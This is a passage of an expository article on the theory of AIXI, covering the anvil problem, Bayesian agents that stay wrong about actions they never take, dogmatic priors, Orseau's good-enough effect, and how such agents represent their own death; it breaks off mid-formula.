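# The anvil problem for reinforcement learners: untried actions, unobserved death and off-policy AIXI

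## What are AIXI and the anvil problem?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn how to act from reward, a number they receive after each action and try to make large over time. AIXI is an idealised reinforcement learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and described in a 2005 book. No computer can run it, but theorists use it as a standard for what an agent could do with unlimited computation and almost no prior knowledge of its surroundings. A field called universal artificial intelligence has developed around it. The anvil problem is an objection to using AIXI as this standard. According to the objection, a physical agent built this way would sooner or later destroy its own hardware, because it cannot represent the fact that its computation happens inside the world it acts on.

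### The definition of AIXI

At each step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$, such as the movement of a limb, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_t$, which here is always between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is everything the agent and environment have exchanged before step $t$.

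A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probabilities of the next percept for every history and action. $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent sends the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar separates the percepts, to which the environment assigns probabilities, from the actions, which are inputs to which it assigns no probabilities.

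The value of a policy in an environment is the discounted reward that the policy can expect to collect from the current history onwards:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \;\Big|\; h_{<t}\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as one now. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front only rescales the sum so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1.

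If the agent knew its environment, it could work out the policy with the highest value and follow it. AIXI does not know its environment. It starts instead from a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidates, the lower semicomputable environments. These are the environments for which a program can approximate every probability from below, by a series of guesses that only rise, without ever needing to know how close it has come. The class is huge, and every environment that a computer could simulate belongs to it. AIXI's overall prediction is an average over the whole class, the mixture:

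$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\;\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight. Program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, shows that this choice matters. It considers a standard measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, again weighted by simplicity. If the measure uses a different machine from the one AIXI uses, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

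Experience changes the weights by Bayes' rule. After the history $h_{<t}$ the weight of an environment is

$$w_\nu(h_{<t}) = w_\nu\;\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave them a lower probability. Suppose there are only two environments, with equal weights, and pressing a button gives a reward with probability 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. After one press that gives a reward, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The press itself is not evidence for either environment, because each assigns probabilities only to percepts, given the actions.

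That leaves the choice of action. With a fixed last step $m$ and no discounting, which keeps the formula short, AIXI chooses

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big(r_t+\dots+r_m\big)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Every possible future has a total reward and a probability under the mixture. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come at one step, and each maximum picks the best action for that step given everything that would have happened by then. There is no separate term for curiosity; AIXI explores when it expects the information to bring more later reward than exploring gives up. The formula for the present action contains the maxima for all later steps, so AIXI plans as if, at every future step, it will compute the best action from an intact history and send that action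 to the environment.

### A player outside the game

AIXI is usually compared to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses the buttons. She may know very little about the game, but she doesn't think it is running her brain. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use this comparison to explain why they call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. A Cartesian agent stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it. AIXI adapts its actions to what it sees, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

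*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, is uncertain only about which one it is, and can treat himself as an indivisible thing that never changes. AIXI's formula describes an agent like Alexei. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is a physical part of the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so the world can damage or improve her, and there may be no clear boundary where her inputs and outputs begin.

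Any real robot will be in Emmy's position, but AIXI's definition rules this out for AIXI, for a further, purely mathematical reason. All the environments in its class are lower semicomputable, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. A world containing a machine that ran AIXI exactly would therefore lie outside AIXI's class of hypotheses, so no amount of evidence could convince AIXI that AIXI exists, as Rob Bensinger pointed out in *Solomonoff Cartesianism* (2014).

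AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI defined by Hutter, has the same difficulty. It searches for proofs that a decision program performs well and considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ units of time per step. It needs computing time of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$, so programs of 1,000 bits already require more than $10^{300}$ units. Bensinger points out that AIXItl is itself longer than $l$ bits, so it is too big to appear among its own hypotheses.

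### Yudkowsky's claim

The usually cited origin of the anvil problem is a March 2008 comment on the blog Overcoming Bias by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He was responding to the idea that anyone with enough computing time could build a working AI out of AIXItl, which he called a popular but false belief. His main reason was that both AIXI and AIXItl would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads to test some hypothesis on which doing so brings reward, because they cannot represent the possibility that an event in the outside world might change the structure of their own computation. He added that AIXI could not represent the idea of drugs either, let alone suicide.

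Yudkowsky had been working on the same gap for some years. In 2003, he argued on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence that AIXItl would do badly in a situation like the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, because it would not account for the copy's choice mirroring its own. That example involves no death. The anvil example made the point vivid, and Bensinger, who credits Yudkowsky with the name "anvil problem", later expanded it into a short story. In the story, AIXI predicts the course of laboratory experiments better than any human, so its impressed makers let it design its own experiments, and it picks up an anvil.

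Why would a reward maximiser do anything so reckless? An invented case with numbers shows how the calculation could come out that way. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ has a lever that reliably pays 0.5 at every step, so its value is 0.5 if it never does anything else. Next to the lever is a button it has not pressed. It gives weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that the button pays 1 every time, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that the button pays nothing and changes nothing. Pressing once, and then doing whatever proves best, has the value

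$$0.1\times 1 \;+\; 0.9\times(0.01\times 0 + 0.99\times 0.5) \;\approx\; 0.55$$

so it should press. One wasted step is a small price for a one-in-ten chance of doubling its income. Now replace the harmless hypothesis by one on which the button ends all reward for good. The value of pressing drops to 0.1 and the agent should leave the button alone. It doesn't even need to be sure of the danger. If a little over 9 percentage points of the weight move from "harmless" to "ends all reward", the experiment stops being worthwhile.

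Yudkowsky's claim thus has two parts. The first, that AIXI has no hypothesis in which an event in the environment alters AIXI's own computation, is true by construction, because every environment in the class takes the actions as given. The second, that AIXI will therefore drop the anvil, doesn't follow so directly. The class contains environments that give zero reward forever after an anvil falls (a program for one is easy to write), and AIXI could avoid anvils for that reason alone if such environments had enough weight. Whether they would is a separate question, and some specialists on AIXI reject the inference from the first part to the second.

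Another criticism in the same comment is that the mathematics of AIXI assumes an agent can always recover what it has lost. This is wrong about the definition, since none of the formulas above requires losses to be recoverable. Some of the guarantees theorists have proved for agents of this kind do need such a condition. Without it, an agent can still run, but those guarantees no longer apply.

### Three problems under one name

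The anvil problem involves at least three difficulties: AIXI has never dropped an anvil on itself, it would learn nothing from doing so, and it cannot describe what the blow would do to its computation. Each difficulty can occur without the others.

The formula for the weights keeps the ratio between two environments' weights fixed as long as both give the same probabilities to everything that has happened so far, even if they predict very different results from an action the agent has not taken. A delivery robot that has always left the building by the north door may therefore be quite wrong about the south door. A thousand more trips through the north door may not correct the mistake, though one trip through the south door might. The robot's body is in no danger here, and the mistake does not depend on how the robot understands itself.

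An agent can learn from an ordinary mistake because the low reward stays in its history, but after a lethal mistake it receives no percept to learn from. Even an agent with a perfectly accurate picture of itself as a machine can face this problem. It may know that it is the circuit board in the cabinet and that high voltage destroys circuit boards, but not know which of two unlabelled switches carries the voltage. AIXI's mathematics may bear on this problem, because the probabilities it assigns to the next percept can add up to less than 1, and Wyeth and Hutter connect the shortfall with the possibility that the interaction stops.

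Whether AIXI can represent itself depends on which hypotheses it has. It can come to model its own hardware. For example, one environment in its class might be a program that simulates the physics of the whole laboratory, including the computer that runs the agent. The program reads the agent's percepts from the simulated camera cable and writes the agent's actions into the simulated motor cable. The simulation could be accurate down to every transistor, but the simulated computer would never determine what goes into the motor cable. The action comes from outside the simulation at each step, and actions would keep coming after the simulated computer was destroyed.

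Bensinger's follow-up essay, *The Problem with AIXI*, describes this as a barrier that only sensory bits and action bits can cross, and argues that better data about the hardware will not remove it. He says that what AIXI would expect to experience after the anvil lands depends on what it has seen before. If it had only ever seen a laboratory, it would probably expect to see more of the laboratory. If it had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the lens was gone. These are guesses about an agent nobody can run, but in both cases AIXI fails to predict that its experience will end.

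This last difficulty can arise without any risk of death. The essay *AIXI and Existential Despair* imagines an approximation of AIXI running on a physical computer inside an indestructible box. It predicts that the agent will probably arrive at a physical model of the world, which leads it to doubt that its decisions have any effect, and then behave erratically. Yudkowsky's example of drugs is another case, since an agent can survive a drug and learn from it if it has some way to describe what the drug did. The same difficulty affects the upgrade example, because an agent that cannot connect its hardware with its own reasoning has no good reason to predict that a faster processor would make it think better.

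### Three meanings of "off-policy"

Much of the argument about the anvil problem uses the term "off-policy", which has caused some confusion because it can refer to data, values or prescribed behaviour. The term "on-policy" is simpler and refers to the actions and histories that the agent's own policy produces.

Off-policy data come from a policy other than the one the agent is learning about or would follow itself. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of human drivers. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of a policy that the agent does not follow. A cautious driving program might estimate how much time a faster style would save, without ever driving that way. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A program can use the human recordings only to predict what other cars will do, without estimating the value of any policy. It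 can also use records of its own driving to estimate how well a different style would have worked.

In the literature on AIXI, "off-policy" often refers to the actions a policy prescribes after a history it would not have produced. For most purposes, these actions have no practical importance. Suppose AIXI's best first action is "left". While AIXI is in control, a history that begins with "right" has probability zero, so changing what the policy prescribes after such histories would not change its value at the start. Defining AIXI as the policy with the highest value under the mixture therefore leaves those actions open. Wyeth and Hutter note in passing that an optimal policy may ignore the step-by-step maximisation there. The usual convention is to apply the formula for choosing actions anyway. AIXI takes the history as it stands, including the "right" it would not have chosen, updates its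 weights and picks the best action from there.

The convention matters once AIXI runs on hardware that someone can tamper with. An electrode in the circuitry might send "right" to the motors when AIXI had computed "left", and AIXI would then actually face a history it would never have produced. Hardened AIXI, first published as off-policy AIXI, differs from ordinary AIXI only in what it does after such histories.

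## Why can a learner stay wrong about actions it never takes?

If the true environment is among a Bayesian agent's hypotheses, the agent's estimate of how much reward its policy will bring becomes accurate in the long run. This guarantee covers only the policy the agent follows. The agent may predict everything that happens to it almost perfectly and still be badly mistaken about an action it has never taken, and more experience under the same policy may never correct the mistake.

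### What the guarantee covers

Call the true environment $\mu$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that for every $\mu$ in the agent's class and every policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t\to\infty$$

with probability 1, when $\pi$ chooses the actions and $\mu$ returns the percepts. The first term is the agent's estimate of the value of its policy, calculated from the mixture $\xi$, and the second is the true value. This result is called on-policy value convergence. Hutter had proved a weaker version in 2005, which covered only the expected size of the error.

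The proof starts from the fact that the mixture includes the true environment $\mu$ with some weight $w_\mu$, so it assigns any sequence of percepts, however long, at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability. If the shortest program for $\mu$ has 100 bits, the mixture's probability is never less than $2^{-100}$ times the true one. A mixture that gave each percept half its true probability would reach this limit in 100 steps, so errors of that size cannot continue forever. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability for any event in the agent's future, if the agent keeps following $\pi$. Because the mixture's errors are limited, $D$ shrinks to zero. Value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so the estimated and true values differ by at most $D$ and also converge.

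The theorem holds for every policy, but only with probability 1 over the histories that policy would produce, so it doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs about policies the agent never follows. The delivery robot, for example, always leaves by the north door. Under a policy of always leaving by the south door, its actual history has probability zero, and a statement that holds with probability 1 can fail on any set of histories with probability zero. The proof doesn't connect the robot's percepts at the north door with the accuracy of its beliefs about the south door.

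Leike proves the same convergence for an agent that relies on one hypothesis at a time, the one that gives the shortest combined description of the environment and the percepts. That guarantee also covers only the agent's own policy, so this limit isn't caused by averaging over many hypotheses.

### Odds that never move

An example shows how large the remaining mistake can be. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.6 at every step if it takes the north door. It gives weight 0.75 to the hypothesis that the south door leads into a yard it can never leave, where it will get no more reward. It gives weight 0.25 to the hypothesis that the south door opens onto a short cut, where it gets 1 at every step from then on. Going south therefore has an estimated value of $0.25\times 1 + 0.75\times 0 = 0.25$, which is less than 0.6, so the robot goes north.

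Both hypotheses give the same probability to every percept at the north door. After any number of trips through it, the odds between them are

$$\frac{w_{\text{yard}}(h_{<t})}{w_{\text{short cut}}(h_{<t})} = \frac{0.75}{0.25}\times\frac{\nu_{\text{yard}}(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\nu_{\text{short cut}}(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})} = 3\times 1 = 3$$

If the short cut is real, the robot loses 0.4 of value for ever. Its estimate of its own policy's value, 0.6, is exactly right from the first step, so on-policy convergence holds throughout. The robot never discovers the short cut, despite sound reasoning and no bad luck, because it never takes the one action that would tell the two environments apart.

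The robot's mistake persists because the robot underrates the south door. If it had overrated the door, it would have gone through and found out. An agent's own choices therefore tend to correct excessive optimism about an action, as long as the agent can still learn afterwards, but excessive pessimism tends to persist because it leads the agent to avoid the action. Leike makes the same point about whole policies: an agent that wrongly thinks a better policy is worse than its own may not follow it, and so may not learn how good it is.

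### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* generalises the robot's predicament. Leike and Hutter show that a suitable choice of starting weights can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They call these weights the dogmatic prior because the agent sticks to an arbitrary ideology for fear of "hell" (zero reward for ever).

The construction begins with any computable policy $\pi$, any small number $\varepsilon > 0$ and any universal mixture $\xi$, which is a mixture of the kind AIXI uses, with some positive weight on every environment in the class. From these it builds an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ exactly for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the first different action, $\nu$ gives zero reward for ever. The new mixture is

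$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The two coefficients add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal mixture allows. After the agent has followed $\pi$ for any length of time, $\nu$ and $\xi$ have given its percepts the same probabilities, so their shares of the total are still $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$. If the agent keeps to $\pi$, both give the same value, $V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t})$. If it deviates, $\nu$ contributes nothing and $\xi$ can contribute at most its share, so

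$$\text{value of deviating} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon$$

The theorem is that whenever the agent has so far acted as $\pi$ prescribes and $V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t})$ is above $\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes next is the only optimal one under $\xi'$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\pi$ is "do nothing", an AIXI with this prior sits still as long as it estimates that sitting still is worth more than 0.01, even if getting up would be worth 0.99.

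The theorem needs each of its conditions. The policy $\pi$ has to be computable, because otherwise $\nu$ might not belong to AIXI's class. If the value of $\pi$ falls below $\varepsilon$, the agent risks little by deviating and may do so. The history has to be consistent with $\pi$ because $\nu$ assigns probability zero to any reward above zero after a deviation. If the agent deviated by accident and received such a reward, $\nu$ would lose all its weight at once and would no longer keep the agent on $\pi$. But while the value of $\pi$ stays above $\varepsilon$, an agent in control of its actions has no reason to deviate.

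On-policy convergence still holds for this agent because $\xi'$ gives positive weight to every environment in the class. The agent predicts its own percepts as well as any other AIXI would after the same history.

### What the dogmatic prior does to claims of optimality

Before this result, theorists had proved AIXI optimal in several senses. One was Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of environments AIXI considers, even a policy of bumping into the nearest wall forever. For any policy, the class contains environments that reward it and punish other policies, so no other policy can match it in every environment.

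AIXI is also "balanced" Pareto optimal, meaning it has the highest average value over all environments when the average uses AIXI's own weights. This average is the intelligence measure described earlier, and AIXI scores highest on it more or less by definition, because AIXI is the policy that maximises it. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can do very badly on a measure that uses other weights, since the dogma may be a terrible policy. Conversely, for any computable policy, even "do nothing", and any chosen margin, there are weights that put the policy's score within that margin of the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine.

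The theorem shows only that some universal priors have this effect. Its construction gives almost all of the weight to an environment designed for the proof, so a defender of AIXI could fairly reply that nobody would choose such a prior. But excluding these priors would require a criterion for what makes a universal Turing machine natural, and Leike and Hutter saw no sign of one in 2015. Another negative result doesn't depend on an odd choice of prior.

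### Every Bayesian agent can stop too soon

Asymptotic optimality survives these criticisms best. An agent meets this standard if, in every environment of the class, its value approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. A weaker version requires this only of the average over time. In their 2017 survey *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter call the weaker version the only criterion yet known for general environments that is neither trivial nor subjective.

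AIXI doesn't meet even the weaker version, as Laurent Orseau, another theorist of universal artificial intelligence, proved in work published in 2010 and 2013. In Leike's restatement, the result covers every Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses include all computable environments. Such an agent maximises value under its mixture of those hypotheses. Whatever its prior, there is an environment in which, from some point on, its value is always exactly 1/2 below the best attainable.

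The proof uses an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and an exploratory action that starts a long trip without reward. A trip that starts at step $t$ lasts until the rewards after it make up at most $1/t$ of the total discount weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a trip that starts at step 100 takes 459 steps and one that starts at step 10,000 takes 917. An agent that leaves late therefore gives up nearly all the discounted reward it would get from the safe action.

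Suppose that the agent went on such trips infinitely often. The true value of its policy at each departure is at most $1/t$, which shrinks towards zero. By on-policy convergence, the agent's own estimate at those moments would shrink towards zero too. But the agent has the true environment among its hypotheses. That hypothesis is deterministic and always predicts correctly, so its weight never drops below its starting value $w_\mu$, and it alone contributes at least $w_\mu/2$ to the agent's estimate of the value of staying at home. An agent that maximises estimated value would not choose a trip with a lower estimate than that, so the trips must stop after some step $t_0$.

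Suppose a second environment is the same as the first until $t_0$, but from then on the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent has the same history in both environments, so in the second it keeps collecting 1/2 and never finds out that it could have 1. The second environment belongs to the class because it is computable, since $t_0$ can be written into its program as a constant.

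Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The agent eventually decides that its present strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth it. The proof relies heavily on the positive result, on-policy convergence, because the agent stops exploring as a result of having learned accurately what its exploring brings.

Orseau's result is weaker than the dogmatic prior result in one respect. The step $t_0$ depends on the prior, so the second environment is tailored to one agent, and an agent with different prior weights might do well in it. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often a Bayesian agent would miss something in the environments it is likely to meet, only that no prior gives a guarantee for all environments.

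### Stopping after one hundred steps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a smaller example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other action, the gamble, gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or it may give 0 forever.

The agent starts with weight 1/2 on the hypothesis that the action never gives a reward, and weight $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ on the hypothesis that it starts giving rewards at step $i$, for $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. The chance that the action gives rewards from the beginning is therefore 1/4.

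At step 0 the agent can gamble once and go back to the safe action if it gets nothing. This plan has the value

$$0.25\times 1 + 0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

Never gambling is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore early in its life.

Suppose the agent gambles at step 100 and gets nothing. This refutes every hypothesis on which the gamble pays from step 100 or earlier. The hypothesis that it never pays now has weight 102/103, and all the others together have 1/103. Even on the generous assumption that every one of the others would make the next attempt succeed, a further attempt is worth at most

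$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.9\times 0.5 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \;\approx\; 0.455$$

The safe action is worth 0.5, which is more than the agent expects from the gamble, so it never gambles again. Taking the safe action doesn't change the weights of the hypotheses, because they all give the same prediction for it. At step 1,000,000 the weight of "never pays" is still 102/103. If the gamble in fact pays 1 from step 150 on, the agent earns half of what it could from then on.

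A more patient agent would hold out longer. If the latest failure came at step $k$, the hypotheses on which the gamble ever pays have a combined weight of $\frac{1}{k+3}$, and a little algebra shows that another attempt can be worthwhile only if

$$k < \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - 2$$

The limit is 8 for $\gamma = 0.9$, 98 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 998 for $\gamma = 0.999$. For any fixed discount factor below 1, there is a step after which a single failure permanently ends exploration.

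The agent can be Bayes-optimal and still wrong, because Bayes-optimality only requires it to choose the best action given its beliefs. After the failure at step 100, another attempt would gain at most 0.5 of value with probability 1/103 and lose 0.05 with probability 102/103, so the expected loss is about ten times the expected gain. The agent declines to try again even in the world where the attempt would succeed, because its history there is the same as in the worlds where it would fail. In that world it would choose differently if it knew more, but it expects to lose more value by finding out than the knowledge would be worth.

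Cohen and colleagues think it may be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, because exploration can be dangerous. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something enormous.

### When evidence carries over to untried actions

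People have well-founded beliefs about many things they have never done. Someone who has dropped cups knows what will happen if they drop a plate. A Bayesian agent can learn this way too, and a simplicity prior helps because a short program often uses one rule for many actions.

A robot is in a building with twenty doors, each either open or permanently locked. It assigns probability 1/4 to all the doors being open, 1/4 to all being locked, and 1/2 to each door's state having been set by a separate fair coin toss. At the start, the probability that the twentieth door is open is 1/2. The robot then tries a different door and finds it open. This rules out "all locked" and makes the other two hypotheses equally likely, so the probability for the twentieth door rises to 0.75. After the robot has found ten doors open, that probability is about 0.999, even though it has never tried the twentieth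 door.

This does not contradict the earlier example, in which the odds never changed. The robot's belief about the twentieth door changed because its initial hypotheses made different predictions about the first ten. Evidence from the actions it tried ruled out some of those hypotheses, and the one that became most probable happened to make a prediction about the untried action too.

Another hypothesis is that all the doors are open except the twentieth. Its program needs extra code for the exception. If that code takes ten bits, the hypothesis starts with 1/1024 of the weight of "all open", and the ratio is the same after the robot has opened the other nineteen doors. Opening those doors can therefore reduce the robot's doubt about the twentieth to roughly this level, but no further. The level depends on the length of the extra code, and therefore on the programming language. In a language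 where "all except the twentieth" is the shorter program by ten bits, the same nineteen open doors would leave the robot nearly certain that the twentieth is locked.

Ordinary sequence prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of language. When a predictor with a simplicity prior guesses each next bit of a computable sequence, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Changing the language changes this length by at most a constant. A bad language therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes, because every new bit tests the predictor's hypotheses. But an agent's actions determine which tests take place. A ten-bit handicap that a predictor would overcome after a few surprises can last forever if an agent never takes the action that would reveal it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* argues that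 for this reason AIXI can have no counterpart to the theorem that limits the effect of the choice of language on sequence prediction.

An ordinary simplicity prior does not exclude dogmatic hypotheses either. For every computable policy, AIXI's class includes an environment that punishes all deviations from it, and the prior gives that environment some positive weight. With a sensible language this weight may be too small to affect any decision, but it does not change as long as the agent follows the policy.

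Restricting the class of environments helps only under further conditions. Leike considers finite environments in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can get from any state to any other whatever policy it follows, so there are no traps. Hutter showed that Bayes-optimal agents are asymptotically optimal in these environments if they become more patient over time, so that exploring everything again takes up a shrinking share of the future they plan for. With a fixed discount factor such as 0.99, this result no longer applies, and a prior similar to the dogmatic one can keep an agent on an inferior policy forever, even though any mistake it made by trying something else would be reversible.

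## What can an agent learn about a death it never observes?

A robot that wrongly fears the south door could correct its mistake by going through the door once, but an agent that underrates a lethal danger can't learn this way, because the action that would prove it wrong also kills it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out what AIXI and similar agents can believe about their own death. AIXI can assign a probability to its death, and this probability affects its choices. But each time AIXI survives a danger, it lowers that probability, even if the danger hasn't changed.

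### Two definitions of death

Some of the environments in AIXI's class are semimeasures, whose probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. AIXI's candidates are programs, and some programs get stuck in an endless loop and never produce another output. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so a mixture that a program can approximate from below has to include them. After the history $h_{<t}$ and the action $a_t$, the missing probability is

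$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

If an environment assigns probability 0.6 to a green light and 0.3 to a red light, and no other percept is possible, the missing probability is 0.1.

Martin and colleagues interpret this number as the probability that the agent dies at step $t$. A policy chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent can't act again. The definition covers any series of death probabilities, because for each series some semimeasure has exactly those shortfalls.

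Their other definition treats death as a state the agent can never leave, where it receives the same "death percept" at every step, whatever it does. Someone has to decide what reward this percept carries.

The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises value, provided the death percept carries a reward of 0. The proof converts any environment $\mu$ into a second environment $\mu'$ that keeps the probabilities of all ordinary percepts and assigns the missing probability to the death percept. This adds only terms with reward 0 to the expected reward, so every policy has the same value in both environments.

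For example, suppose a job pays 1 at every step but carries a 1% risk of death each time, and the agent dies before it gets paid for that step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of doing this job forever is

$$0.01\times\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.99^{k}\times 0.99^{k+1} \;\approx\; 0.497$$

An agent that knew the risk would therefore prefer a safe job with a reward of 0.5. It would not need an explicit idea of death to do so, because futures without percepts contribute nothing to the sum.

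AIXI can therefore represent the end of its percepts. In the comments under *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger objects that a halting program describes the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI. This distinction would matter to an agent that cared what happened after its death, but both futures are worth 0 to an agent that maximises its own reward.

### How the reward range changes the agent's attitude to death

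If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no future is worse than death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will then never choose an action certain to kill it at once, as long as some other action has a value above 0.

If all rewards are negative, the same agent kills itself at the first opportunity. Suppose a lever pays 0.5 at every step and a switch kills the agent. The lever is worth 0.5 and the switch 0, so the agent pulls the lever. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the range from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,0]$. The lever is then worth −0.5, but the switch is still worth 0, so the agent chooses the switch.

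This is surprising because subtracting the same number from every reward normally lowers the value of all policies equally, so it doesn't change an agent's choices. But a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from. In the two-job example, the safe job's value falls from 0.5 to −0.5, while the dangerous job's value falls only from 0.497 to 0, so the dangerous job becomes the better one.

A designer can prevent this reversal by adding an explicit death percept and lowering its reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues consider using the reversal as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, perhaps before it became dangerous to people. They suggest this only tentatively, because a suicidal agent might be dangerous too, and giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a hard design problem.

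The result also depends on whether value includes rewards received before death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) compares two definitions of value that differ only for semimeasures. One ignores any future that ends early, including the rewards earned before the end. Suppose an agent plans ten steps ahead without discounting. It can earn 1 on each of two steps and then die, or earn 0.1 on each of ten steps and live. If rewards before death count, the short life is worth 2 and the long one 1. Under the definition that ignores futures that end early, the short life is worth 0, so the agent chooses the long one.

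### Does missing probability really mean death?

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether the missing probability should be interpreted as a chance of death. A program that stops producing output may describe a world that ends, or it may just be a poor predictor that has run out of predictions. In the second case, the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of death.

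To make decisions under this alternative, the agent treats a semimeasure as a set of probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. The agent then judges each policy by the distribution that is worst for that policy.

If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the value is the same as under the death interpretation. With other rewards, the two interpretations can lead to different choices. In an example from the same paper, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. These are the only rewards, and the discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing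 action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation after a missing percept is a reward of 1 at every step. This adds 2/3 to the value of action 2, raising it to 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2.

The ignorance interpretation also removes the attraction of death when rewards are negative. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 at every step, so the agent avoids actions with missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies this much pessimism, and they suggest there may be a better way to redistribute the missing probability.

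When rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do, AIXI makes the same decisions under either interpretation. It has reason to avoid an action if it expects no percepts afterward. But it may not expect a falling anvil to end its percepts.

### Why survival makes a danger look smaller

Every risky environment has a safe counterpart, in which each percept's probability is divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example of the lights, green goes from 0.6 to 2/3 and red from 0.3 to 1/3. Both lights are more probable in the safe counterpart, so seeing either one raises the safe counterpart's weight relative to the risky environment's. If neither appears, the agent is dead and can't update its weights. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds of the risky environment against its safe counterpart therefore never rise, and that they fall whenever the agent survives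 a step that could have killed it.

Suppose a robot works at a machine that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step under one hypothesis and never under the other. The hypotheses start with equal weights and agree about everything else. After $n$ survived steps the odds are

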